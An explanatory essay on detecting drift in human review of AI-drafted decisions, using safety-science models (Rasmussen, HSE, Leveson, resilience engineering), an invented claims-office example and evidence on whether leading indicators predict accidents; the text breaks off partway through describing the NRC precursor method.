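# Leading indicators of eroding safety margins in operations that rely on AI

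## Safety margins, drift and leading indicators

Many organisations now let an AI system prepare a decision and have a person check it before it takes effect. Insurers do this with claims, hospitals with clinical notes, and software firms with code. The AI is wrong some of the time, and the organisation tolerates this because a reviewer can catch errors before they cause harm. The practice is common even for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

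*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-drafted notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the reviewers corrected about 88% of the faulty ones. But that result describes particular reviewers during one study. In an office, people do the same checking for months or years under changing targets, and often nobody measures their accuracy again.

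In safety research, a safety margin is the distance between how an operation now runs and the point at which an ordinary error becomes an accident. Drift is the gradual loss of that margin through small changes that each seem reasonable at the time. The practical question is whether an organisation can detect drift in its human checking before an accident reveals it.

### Rasmussen's boundary model

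The best-known account of drift is Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen describes a workplace as a space of possible ways to do the job, bounded by three limits. The first is economic failure, where the work costs more than the business can bear. The second is a workload that staff will not accept. The third is what he called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and an operation that crosses it may have an accident.

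Inside this space, no instruction settles every detail of a job, so people try things, and their methods vary from day to day in a way that Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower cost, and workers discover which methods take less effort. Both pressures shift the work away from the economic and workload limits, and therefore towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but in Rasmussen's view they hold the margin only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

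People would stop short of the boundary if they could see it, but usually they cannot. One reason is that engineers protect hazardous systems with several defences in a row, so that no single failure does harm. Rasmussen observed that in such a system a breach of one defence "has no immediate, visible effect". A worker who skips a check sees the job finish normally. Whether skipping it was safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the worker does not know. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the conditions for the accident to separate decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the running of the ship. The people responsible were each trying to save money within their own remit, and none of them knew the full situation.

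Rasmussen concluded from court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl that systematic migration under cost pressure had caused these accidents, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. All four cases ended in disaster, which weakens them as evidence. Accident investigators will usually find a series of small concessions on safety, but firms that made similar concessions without an accident never reach the courts. The model therefore describes how margins can shrink, but not how fast or how often they do, and its boundaries have no units of measurement.

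In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals and added a line inside the accident boundary to mark the limit that an organisation treats as acceptable. Staff sometimes cross this line, and usually nothing happens. After enough crossings, the organisation moves the line outwards, and the exception becomes normal practice. Long periods without an accident encourage the move. Cook and Rasmussen noted that only accidents show unambiguously where the true boundary lies, and they knew of little or no work on locating an operation's current position.

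They also distinguished slow movement from sudden jumps. When every bed in a hospital is full, a small event in one unit can disrupt others. In one case, a patient's setback in intensive care halted another patient's operation after the anaesthetic had begun. A measure that managers check monthly can track slow movement but may give no warning of a jump.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An organisation that wants to stay within safe limits needs some measure of how close it is to them. Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he argued that competing firms constantly adapt, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

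Safety managers divide indicators into lagging and leading ones. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries or accidents. A leading indicator changes before accidents happen and so can warn of them. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, urged chemical firms to use both. HSE argued that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that failures discovered after a major incident frequently surprise senior managers who sincerely believed their controls were working.

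People use "leading" and "lagging" more loosely than these definitions suggest. When an incident reveals that an important control has failed, HSE counts the failure as lagging, even if the incident was a near miss that harmed nobody. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that HSE's guide contradicts itself. Its formal definition places an alarm that fails a routine test under a leading indicator, but one of its examples places the same failure under a lagging one. The two definitions above follow the simplest sense that Hopkins examined, which separates direct measures of harm from measures of what comes before harm.

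Hopkins went on to argue that the label matters less than how often the counted event occurs. A national regulator can track an industry's fatality rate because enough deaths occur each year to calculate one. A single plant may go many years without a death, so its managers have to count something more common to tell whether safety is improving or getting worse. Evidence from other hazardous industries is mixed on whether the more common events predict the rare ones.

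### Automation bias

When people check an AI's work, their attention is a safety control that may deteriorate. The most studied failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Effort plays a part, much as it does in Rasmussen's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as an AI's when the correction took extra work.

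Measured rates of automation bias vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. These rates measure different things, and an organisation cannot use them to infer how its own reviewers perform. The pathology figure, for instance, is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, rather than the share of wrong advice that the experts followed.

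*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the skill and vigilance that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on research on automation and does not follow reviewers over time. Still, its claim is plausible enough that a good result in a single early test of reviewers is poor assurance that they will continue to perform well.

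### A running example: 1,200 claims a day

An invented case makes the quantities concrete. An insurer's AI drafts 1,200 claims decisions a day, and ten people check them. That is 120 drafts each, or four minutes a draft in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Three rates describe the arrangement:

- The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong in a way that matters. Here it is 10%, or 120 drafts a day.
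- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop or correct. Here it is 80%, or 96 of the 120.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject or change. Here it is 2%, or about 22 of the 1,080 correct drafts.

The slip rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review:

slip rate = *e* × (1 − *c*)

With these values, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so 2% of drafts, or 24 a day, go out wrong. The formula omits the false override rate because a needless change to a correct draft wastes time and may annoy a claimant, but does not let an AI error through.

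Suppose the work drifts. Managers ask for claims to close the day they arrive. Reviewers notice that the AI nearly always gets small claims right, so they stop opening the attached documents. A team leader lets people approve routine drafts in batches. Everyone could defend each step, but after some months the catch rate has fallen to 41%.

| Per day | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 41% |
|---|---|---|
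| Drafts | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong drafts | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 96 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 24 | 71 |
| Slip rate | 2.0% | 5.9% |

The insurer now issues almost three times as many wrong decisions, but there may not have been an accident. A claimant may appeal, the payments team may query the sum, or the error may be too small to hurt anyone. Suppose that one wrong decision in 10,000 escapes these safeguards and does serious harm, and that such cases arise independently of one another. The insurer should then expect a serious case about every 417 working days at the old rate of 24 wrong decisions a day, and about every 141 at the new rate of 71. Over a quarter of 60 working days, the chance of no serious case is about 87% before the drift and 65% after it. Zero is the most likely count in both periods, so a manager who watches only accidents will probably see no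 change. This is an example of both Hopkins's row of zeros and Rasmussen's breached defence. The margin has shrunk because the later safeguards now have to stop almost three times as many errors.

A better AI does not necessarily restore the safety margin. Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and Cook and Rasmussen thought the safety gains from hospital information technology might vanish this way. If a new model halved the insurer's error rate to 5%, but reviewers relaxed until they caught only 60% of the errors, the slip rate would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, the same as at the start.

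### What the organisation can see

The insurer could track the slip rate directly if it knew *e* and *c*, but it usually knows neither. Its software records who opened a draft, for how long, and whether that person accepted or changed it. It does not record whether an accepted draft was right, or whether a change corrected an error or spoiled a good decision. The override rate, which is the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change, therefore counts both kinds of change together. To learn *e*, someone has to work out the right answers to a sample of claims independently of the AI. Learning *c* requires knowing which drafts were wrong and what the reviewers did with them. Both tasks take skilled people away from the queue, which is the kind of spending that comes under cost pressure.

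So the organisation has plenty of data about behaviour but very little about the two rates that determine the harm. The gap may be wider with AI agents because they can produce work faster than people can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can be active long before any specific failure gets past oversight. Every candidate leading indicator is an attempt to infer something about *e*, *c* or the slip rate from what an organisation can feasibly observe.

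A leading indicator has to change when the safety margin changes. The number of drafts reviewed per day does not, because it stays at 1,200 whether the catch rate is 80% or 41%, yet a dashboard may well display it as proof of human oversight.

A leading indicator also has to move early enough for somebody to act. Successful appeals partly track the slip rate, but claimants may take weeks to appeal, and those the insurer has overpaid have little reason to complain. By the time appeals rise, the insurer may have been sending out 71 wrong decisions a day for a couple of months. How much warning is needed depends on the response, because retraining ten reviewers takes longer than shortening their queue.

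The hardest condition to meet is that managers must be able to tell a change that signals eroding safety margins from a harmless one. They compare the indicator with its earlier level, but the log looks much the same in either case. Reviewers may spend less time on each draft because they have stopped reading, or because the insurer has installed a faster screen. They may disagree with the AI less often because they have started deferring to it, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as a warning sign, or because the AI has improved.

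## How a leading indicator is derived

An insurer that wanted to watch its reviewers could pick measures from a published list. *A state-of-the-art review of safety leading indicators across diverse industries* (2025) identifies 67, but industries use them so inconsistently that the results are hard to compare. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) recalls that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and that none helped to predict the loss. She argues that decades of searching for general indicators have produced little, and that organisations should derive indicators from how their own operation stays safe.

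One method of deriving a leading indicator starts from the controls an operation relies on, another from the assumptions behind those controls, and a third from the operation's capacity to cope with surprises.

### Starting from the controls

In HSG254, HSE's guide for chemical firms, managers first list the serious incidents a site could have, their immediate causes, and the controls that should prevent them, such as inspection or staff training. For each control, they define success and choose a measure of whether the control achieves it. HSE calls this measure the lagging indicator, using the term broadly to include failures that hurt nobody. Managers then choose leading indicators for the parts of the control that staff must get right every time or that tend to deteriorate. In its worked example of a chemical storage site, HSE allows one lagging indicator and at most two leading indicators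 for each control.

Every leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which a deviation is reported to senior managers. HSE wants the management team to set this tolerance, rather than the person responsible for the activity.

The permit to work, a document that authorises a dangerous maintenance job and sets its conditions, is the part of the example closest to human review. HSE chose two leading indicators for it: the share of permits that adequately specify the hazards and precautions, and the share of jobs that follow the permit. Elsewhere in the example, HSE preferred measures close to the outcome. It rejected the share of equipment inspections done on schedule in favour of the share of equipment that performs properly when tested. It also rejected the share of staff trained for emergencies, because that figure does not show how the emergency system functions.

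In the claims office, the risk is that a wrong decision reaches a claimant, and the control is human review. The lagging indicator could be the number of wrong decisions discovered after the office issues them. One leading indicator could be the share of known faulty drafts that reviewers stop, which is equivalent to testing the equipment. Another could be the share of approvals made after the reviewer opened the attached documents, with a tolerance of 95%.

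Leading and lagging indicators sometimes disagree. If reviewers open the documents but wrong decisions keep rising, HSE would conclude that the control is probably ineffective, perhaps because reviewers open files without reading them. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, HSE advises that the leading indicators are probably too remote from the critical part of the control. Following this advice could be a bad mistake in the claims office, where appeals take time to arrive. If document opening fell to 60% while appeals stayed flat, managers might discard the indicator as irrelevant before the appeals arrived. The advice is safer where failures are discovered quickly.

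Leveson makes a more basic objection, arguing that most industry guides of this type treat an accident as a chain of failures and neglect indirect interactions. For instance, the insurer's payments team might stop querying odd sums because it believes that reviewers check them, while reviewers check sums less carefully because they expect the payments team to query odd ones. An indicator for each team may not expose this, because the problem lies in what each team believes about the other.

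### Starting from the assumptions

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Her method has several steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid, and the hazards, which are the states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Turn each hazard into a constraint that the operation must respect.
3. Map who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
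4. Look for ways in which control could fail. Someone may omit a necessary action, take an unsafe one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
5. Design safeguards against these failures, and record what has to be true for the safeguards to work.

Her main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Its designers required it to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile because they assumed traffic would not exceed that density for 20 years. If traffic became denser, engineers would have to redo many of the calculations.

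Other assumptions concerned people. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the safety arrangements assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and that airlines trained them to do so. According to Leveson, the control centre had for a while had fewer than two controllers on duty at night, nobody had checked whether pilots would obey TCAS, and for a long time the airline had not trained its pilots to do so. An inspector could have discovered the staffing and training problems before the accident. But Leveson selected these assumptions knowing how the accident happened, and an inspector beforehand would have had many more assumptions to check.

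Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking only whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life. She distrusts estimates of how likely failure is. The lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, for example, were estimated to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000. However, almost any assumption about human behaviour could plausibly fail, so the list grows quickly. An early version of her approach found 250 potential risks in a single NASA oversight body, although she reports that most did not need continual assessment.

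Suppose the insurer approved its review process on the assumption that "reviewers have three minutes a case and can judge it without the AI". Reviewers could keep their three minutes and lose the skill, or keep the skill and run out of time, so the assumption needs two indicators. Leveson requires each indicator to come with a method of checking, a time for checking and a planned action, and she wants someone to be responsible for it. With invented thresholds, the result might look like this:

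| | Time | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewers have three minutes for each draft | Reviewers can decide a claim without the AI |
| Measure | Available review minutes divided by drafts received | Agreement with a senior assessor on 200 claims, with the AI's draft hidden |
| When | Daily | Monthly |
| Threshold | Below 3 minutes on two days in a week | Agreement on fewer than 180 claims |
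| Owner | Risk department | Risk department |
| Planned response | Hold non-urgent drafts until the next day and suspend batch approval | Add a second reviewer for complex claims and start regular unaided practice |

The assumption also determines which direction of change is bad. In one of Leveson's NASA examples, longer safety approvals are the warning sign, because engineers who are tired of waiting may start to bypass the approvers. In the claims office, the danger is that reviews take too little time. A manager given only a generic indicator called "review time" would not know whether to worry about a rise or a fall.

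The risk department owns both indicators because the claims manager is under pressure to clear the queue. Leveson suggests independent monitoring for this reason, and also suggests planning the response in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. People may also move the threshold. At Bhopal, the plant turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed any early warning. An insurer with a growing queue could likewise decide that two minutes is enough.

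The insurer can foresee some changes, such as a new version of the AI or a new type of claim. Leveson calls these signposts, and each should trigger a planned review of the assumptions it could invalidate.

There is some evidence that the method finds warning signs people have overlooked. Leveson describes a trial in which Dokas and colleagues applied a related technique to a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. The staff were already using only six of them, and the plant added 14 to its safety management system. This shows that managers found the signs credible, but not that the signs would appear before an accident.

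### Starting from the capacity to cope

A third approach comes from resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when conditions change. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue. Hollnagel regards resilience as something an organisation does, and concludes that no single measurement can represent it.

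Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions about four abilities: responding to events, monitoring what is changing, anticipating later developments and learning from experience. People who know the operation rate each ability on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". He tells them to rate how the organisation typically works rather than its recent accidents. The ratings form a profile of the organisation's strengths and weaknesses.

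Each organisation has to adapt the questions. A rating sheet from ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection and nuclear safety regulator, includes the question of how staff ensure that operations are not drifting from expected performance. The claims office might use these:

- Responding: if a storm doubled the day's claims while two reviewers were ill, who could slow the queue?
- Monitoring: how does the office know that its indicators still track wrong decisions?
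- Anticipating: does anyone test a new version of the AI on old claims before reviewers start to use it?
- Learning: does the office study ordinary days as well as complaints?

The answer to the storm question might be that nobody has authority to slow the queue and that reviewers would approve drafts in batches. Neither the three-minute measure nor the document count would show this on a normal day.

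David Woods, an American researcher who helped found resilience engineering, has written with colleagues about the spare capacity that lets an operation absorb a surprise. Suppose each of the ten reviewers has six hours a day for reviewing, after breaks and meetings. Together they have 3,600 minutes, enough for 1,200 drafts at three minutes each. If the office receives 1,000 drafts a day, it can take another 200 before anyone has to hurry. When the volume reaches 1,200, every draft still gets three minutes, but no spare capacity is left. If one reviewer then falls ill, the time available per draft drops to 2.7 minutes. The office is now like the full hospital that Cook and Rasmussen described. Spare capacity can therefore give an earlier warning than time per draft.

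Woods and colleagues also examined whether an organisation's indicators are balanced, sorting them by whether they concern economy or safety and whether they are backward-looking or forward-looking. The insurer might track the cost per claim, a forecast of next month's volume, and appeals. The first two concern economy, and appeals are a backward-looking measure of safety. Tracking spare capacity as well would add a forward-looking one. Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, similarly presents forward-looking measures as a complement to traditional ones.

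### What each method misses

Suppose the AI's supplier releases a new version. The old version's mistakes were mostly wrong sums, so reviewers learned to check the sums. The new one gets the sums right but sometimes rejects a claim by citing a policy exclusion that does not exist.

HSE's method gives the insurer indicators only for the failures its managers thought of. Reviewers still open the claimant's documents, so that measure stays above 95%, but the documents do not contain the policy wording. If the office tests reviewers with faulty drafts, those drafts probably contain wrong sums, so the first sign of trouble may be an appeal.

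Leveson's method would give a warning if somebody had written down that "the AI's mistakes are mostly in the sums". Quite possibly nobody did, because reviewers picked up this belief through experience and never had to state it. An insurer that bought its AI as ordinary office software may not have recorded why it thought the review process was safe. Leveson acknowledges that reconstructing missing assumptions takes special effort. Treating every new version of the AI as a signpost would at least prompt someone to look for them.

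The grid's question about testing new versions points directly to the problem, even though nobody has foreseen the particular error. But a manager could rate the office "satisfactory" because the supplier sends an email before each release. Hollnagel's 2010 introduction gives no criteria for distinguishing "satisfactory" from "acceptable", so a rating may improve only because a different person did the scoring. Asking for evidence, such as the date and results of the last test, would reduce this problem. An annual rating would also be too slow to detect a decline that takes a few weeks.

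A good profile does not guarantee safety either. Hollnagel argues that a resilient organisation is also safe because the same thing cannot go right and wrong at once, so more successes must mean fewer failures. This follows only if the total amount of work stays the same. If the claims office doubled its volume at the same slip rate, its good and bad decisions would both double.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) contrasts her approach with Safety-II, the school of thought associated with Hollnagel, but the two are useful together for detecting drift. The grid can expose a gap, such as the lack of any test for new versions of the AI. The insurer can then introduce a test and monitor the assumption that staff run it before every release.

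### Monitoring and driving

An organisation also has to decide what an indicator is for. Reiman and Pietikäinen, in *Leading indicators of system safety*, distinguish monitoring safety from driving it, and observe that organisations currently use the same indicators for both. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Indicators of safety culture* (2010), drive indicators are priorities that an organisation chooses for its safety work, while monitor indicators show what is happening, including people's activities, skills and motivation. Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Constructs of leading indicators*, reviewed 93 publications and blamed much of the confusion about leading indicators on a similar failure to separate passive indicators from active ones.

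If the insurer tells each reviewer to spend an hour a week deciding claims without the AI, the number of hours spent this way is a drive indicator. Management expects it to rise, which would show that reviewers are following the instruction. The monthly result on 200 claims with the AI's drafts hidden is a monitor indicator. If the hours rise and the result does not, the practice is not working.

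An indicator's role can also change. The share of approvals for which the reviewer opened the documents starts as a way to monitor reviewers. If a manager makes 95% a personal target for each reviewer, the share becomes a way to drive their behaviour, and the insurer needs another measure to find out whether they read what they open.

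## How well leading indicators have predicted accidents

A carefully derived indicator may still fail to predict accidents. Researchers have tested this in several hazardous industries by comparing changes in indicators with later accidents, and the results are mixed.

### Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. In separate reports published in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker criticised BP for treating a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refinery was safe.

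The injury rate measured a different hazard from the one that caused the explosion. Hopkins distinguishes personal safety, which covers falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers escapes of toxic or flammable material from the plant. Most workplace injuries and deaths come from personal hazards, so the injury rate mainly shows how well a company controls those. It can fall for years while pipes and valves deteriorate. Hopkins had earlier found that Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, also had an excellent injury record but managed its major hazards poorly. An insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged its claims review by how rarely the claims software crashed.

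BP could have tracked a more relevant measure. The Baker Panel noted numerous fires and several hundred losses of containment (escapes of material from the equipment meant to hold it) at Texas City in the previous year. It recommended that BP combine fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries into a single indicator. The counts suggest that the refinery was in poor condition, but managers would have needed figures from earlier years to tell whether it was getting worse.

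### The dispute over labels

The Baker Panel also blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators when it needed leading ones. Hopkins thought the panel had confused whether an indicator is leading with whether it measures the right hazard. He argued that injury rates failed at Texas City because they measured the wrong hazard, and that the indicator the panel recommended was itself lagging by the panel's own definition. BP's internal investigation came close to his view. It preferred leading indicators but accepted lagging ones if they counted relevant incidents that happened often enough.

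Other researchers replied to Hopkins in *Safety Science*. John Wreathall titled his reply "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!", while Johnny Dyreborg focused on the causal relation between leading and lagging indicators. Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues later concluded in *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators* that the distinction does not hold for all indicators.

Distinguishing measures of activity from measures of condition is more useful for detecting drift. HSE drew this distinction when it preferred the results of equipment tests (condition) to the share of inspections done on schedule (activity). Hopkins wanted managers to track both, but the Baker Panel's examples of routine monitoring all measured activity.

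Some warnings are too odd for anyone to have set up an indicator that counts them. Before the explosion at Longford in 1998, part of the plant became unusually cold, and nobody treated this as a warning. Hopkins cites research by Barry Turner showing that warning signs precede virtually every major accident. But Turner's evidence has the same weakness as Rasmussen's, because it comes only from accidents.

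### What 48 studies found

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned York Health Economics Consortium to find out whether leading indicators improve safety at work. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) covers studies published in English since 2010 that compared leading indicators with outcomes such as injuries. The search identified 48 studies from 4,339 records, including 18 in construction and 13 in energy.

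The reviewers found evidence in 27 of the 48 studies that at least some of the indicators were associated with better safety outcomes. The effect was unclear in 20, and they found none in one. The original researchers had reported a positive effect in every study but one. The reviewers discounted many of these claims because nobody had tested whether the results could be due to chance. Most studies included several analyses, and none of those studies showed an effect in every analysis. The high rate of positive reports may also reflect publication bias, since a company has little reason to write up an indicator that failed.

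All 48 studies were observational, meaning that the researchers did not assign some workplaces to use an indicator and others to go without it. The reviewers assessed each study's risk of bias, which is the likelihood that flaws in its design distorted the result. Every study was weak in at least one area, such as how researchers chose the sample or whether they allowed for other influences. The reviewers rated the risk as low for one weak area, moderate for two or three, and high for four or more.

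| Design | What the researchers compared | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-after | Outcomes before and after a new programme or rule | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cohort | Outcomes in groups with different leading indicators | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cross-sectional | Indicators and outcomes measured at one point in time | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Case series | Indicators and outcomes at several companies over time | 0 | 5 | 1 |
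| Case study | Indicators and outcomes at one company over time | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All 48 studies | | 7 | 27 | 14 |

These designs cannot show that the indicators caused the improvements. Ten of the 12 before-after studies followed a single company that introduced something new, such as safety training for managers, and then had fewer accidents. Accidents might have fallen anyway because the company bought better equipment, took on less dangerous work, or started the training after an unusually bad year that was unlikely to recur. Separating these explanations requires a similar group of workplaces without the training, and none of the 48 studies had such a controlled comparison.

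Biased samples further weakened the evidence. One study removed companies with poor safety outcomes from its analysis, and many did not explain how they had chosen their participants. Few researchers adjusted for differences between workplaces. For example, if large firms hold more safety meetings and also have newer machinery, the meetings will appear to prevent injuries that the machinery prevented.

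An indicator does not have to cause accidents to be useful for detecting drift, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. It does have to change reliably before the harm occurs, but many of the 48 studies did not test this either. Fifteen of them treated a new guideline, tool or process as the leading indicator and tested whether accidents fell after its introduction, which evaluates a remedy rather than a warning sign. The 17 cross-sectional studies measured the indicator and the outcome at the same time, so they could not show which had changed first. Causation matters again once managers act on the indicator itself, for example by setting reviewers a target for opening documents.

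The seven studies at low risk of bias had conflicting results. The study by Robson and colleagues is the only one in the review that the reviewers classed as showing no effect. It compared scores from a Canadian safety audit programme with workers' concurrent or later injury claims. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the few that were differed between a firm's first audit and its second. Another study, by Choe and colleagues, covered the five years before and after a change to the US safety standard for steel erection. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell significantly, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

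The most encouraging of the seven studies, by Brandt and colleagues, examined safety climate, which is how workers perceive the priority given to safety in their workplace. In a cohort of 63,500 workers, those who reported four or five safety climate problems had a higher risk of long-term sickness absence than those who reported none. The design was comparatively strong, but sickness absence is a very different outcome from a major accident.

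Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect because the studies measured different things in different ways. They concluded that leading indicators are currently most valuable when an organisation chooses and evaluates them for its own critical controls. This conclusion supports the methods of HSE and Leveson over a standard list of indicators, although the reviewers had no studies comparing the two approaches.

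### Indicators that follow accidents

An indicator can also change because of an accident. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) identifies two earlier studies that examined the relationship between indicators and accidents in both directions. In one, Kongsvik and colleagues surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations about safety climate. The survey results predicted incidents over the next 12 months, and incidents over the previous 12 months predicted the survey results.

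Lingard and colleagues (2017) followed one large infrastructure project for five years. As expected, the number of toolbox talks (short safety briefings for a crew), observations of workers' behaviour and audit results predicted later injury rates. But injury rates also predicted later changes in the number of talks, audits and observations, probably because managers respond to an injury by holding more briefings and inspecting more often.

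This makes a count of safety activity difficult to interpret. More toolbox talks could mean that managers are taking more care, or that somebody has just been hurt. In the claims office, reviewers might likewise spend an extra minute on each draft for a few weeks after a newspaper reports a wrongly refused claim, then return to their usual pace. If the insurer had measured its baseline during those weeks, the return to normal would look like drift.

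Yorio and colleagues tested whether injuries and near misses could predict deaths. They used official records from 24,910 American mines between 2006 and 2017, and compared each mine's reports in one year with whether it had a fatal event in the next, allowing for hours worked. The near misses were serious events, such as fires, roof falls and unplanned explosions, which mines have to report even if nobody is hurt.

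| Each additional event in the previous year | Change in the odds of a fatal event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | +3% | +1% to +5% |
| Reportable injury with no days lost | +4% | +1% to +7% |
| Injury with days lost | +2% | +1% to +3% |
| Permanently disabling injury | +13% | −17% to +54% |

The first three results are statistically significant, and the indicators came before the accidents, as a warning must, but the effects are small. The averages in the paper imply about 180,000 mine-years of data and 413 fatal events, so a typical mine had roughly a one in 440 chance of a fatal event in any year. Ten more near misses would raise the odds by about 34%, to roughly one in 325. A regulator responsible for thousands of mines could reasonably use this to decide where to send inspectors, but a single mine would almost certainly have no deaths the following year, with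 or without the near misses.

Mines also reported about 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event. These mines may have remained dangerous, or the death may have made staff more willing to report. An increase in near-miss reports can therefore reflect greater danger or better reporting, which call for opposite responses.

Injury rates do not always predict deaths. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite an American analysis of 15 years of data from ten construction organisations, in which the rate of recordable injuries (broadly, those that need more than first aid) did not correlate with the rate of deaths. The causes of a cut hand and a crane collapse may have little in common. This result is a reason not to repeat BP's mistake of treating frequent minor events as a substitute for rare serious ones.

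### What American highway agencies track

Many organisations use leading indicators without testing them in this way. The National Academies' *Tracking Safety Leading Indicators to Improve DOT Employee Safety Performance* (2025) surveyed the 50 US state departments of transportation, which build and maintain highways. Of the 43 that replied, 81% recorded leading indicators for the safety of their own staff. Only 17 agencies compared these indicators with lagging ones.

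Agencies most often recorded training logs, training in traffic control around roadworks, first-aid training and the use of safety committees, all of which measure activity. Employees' perception of whether the safety culture was just and fair was among the indicators they recorded least often. This perception is close to safety climate, for which the research evidence is somewhat better, so the agencies seem to have chosen indicators largely because they are easy to record.

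Nineteen agencies listed fewer incidents among the benefits of their programmes. But of the five that agreed to be interviewed as case examples, only Virginia gave quantitative evidence. Its rate of recordable injuries fell 64%, from 5.02 in 2017 to about 1.8 in 2024. Virginia encouraged staff to report near misses, shared the lessons between districts, and gave awards for training and inspections.

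This is a large improvement, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it came from the indicators. Virginia also changed working practices directly, starting a campaign in 2021 against accidents involving reversing vehicles, with compulsory training and steering-wheel covers reminding drivers to check behind them. Such incidents fell from 113 in 2020 to 56 in 2023. Delaware also reported fewer incidents, and its officials acknowledged that they needed more data to attribute the decline to their safety work.

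Virginia's near-miss reports may have been useful as warnings about specific hazards, whether or not the total number of reports rises before accidents. If a machine nearly injures somebody in one district, the agency can alert every other district that uses the same machine. An insurer could likewise tell all ten reviewers about an invented policy exclusion as soon as one of them finds it. This only works if people report what they find. Delaware used to have an online tool for reporting near misses, but staff did not use it and the agency no longer supports it.

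The National Academies drew on construction research because little exists on highway crews, but the construction studies have similar weaknesses. Guo and colleagues followed three building projects. On one of them, the injury rate fell from 18 per million working hours in May 2015 to 10 in July, after the company appointed a full-time safety manager. On a site working 100,000 hours a month, those rates would correspond to about two injuries and one injury, so the change could easily be due to chance. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019), a study of 47 projects, explains that research covering several employers is more likely to have enough data to reveal an association.

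### Turning a near miss into a probability

The York review searched for studies that used the concept of a leading indicator, so it could have missed research on specific warning signs that went by another name. One of the most developed methods of this kind is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event or fault that could have been part of a sequence leading to an accident, and the programme estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor core.

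The method has several steps:

1. Analysts search reports from plants and inspectors for events and faults that weakened a plant's defences.
2. They take a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and the probability of each failure.
3. They enter the failures that actually occurred as certain. Defences that worked, or that nobody needed, keep their normal probability of failing.
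4. They calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.

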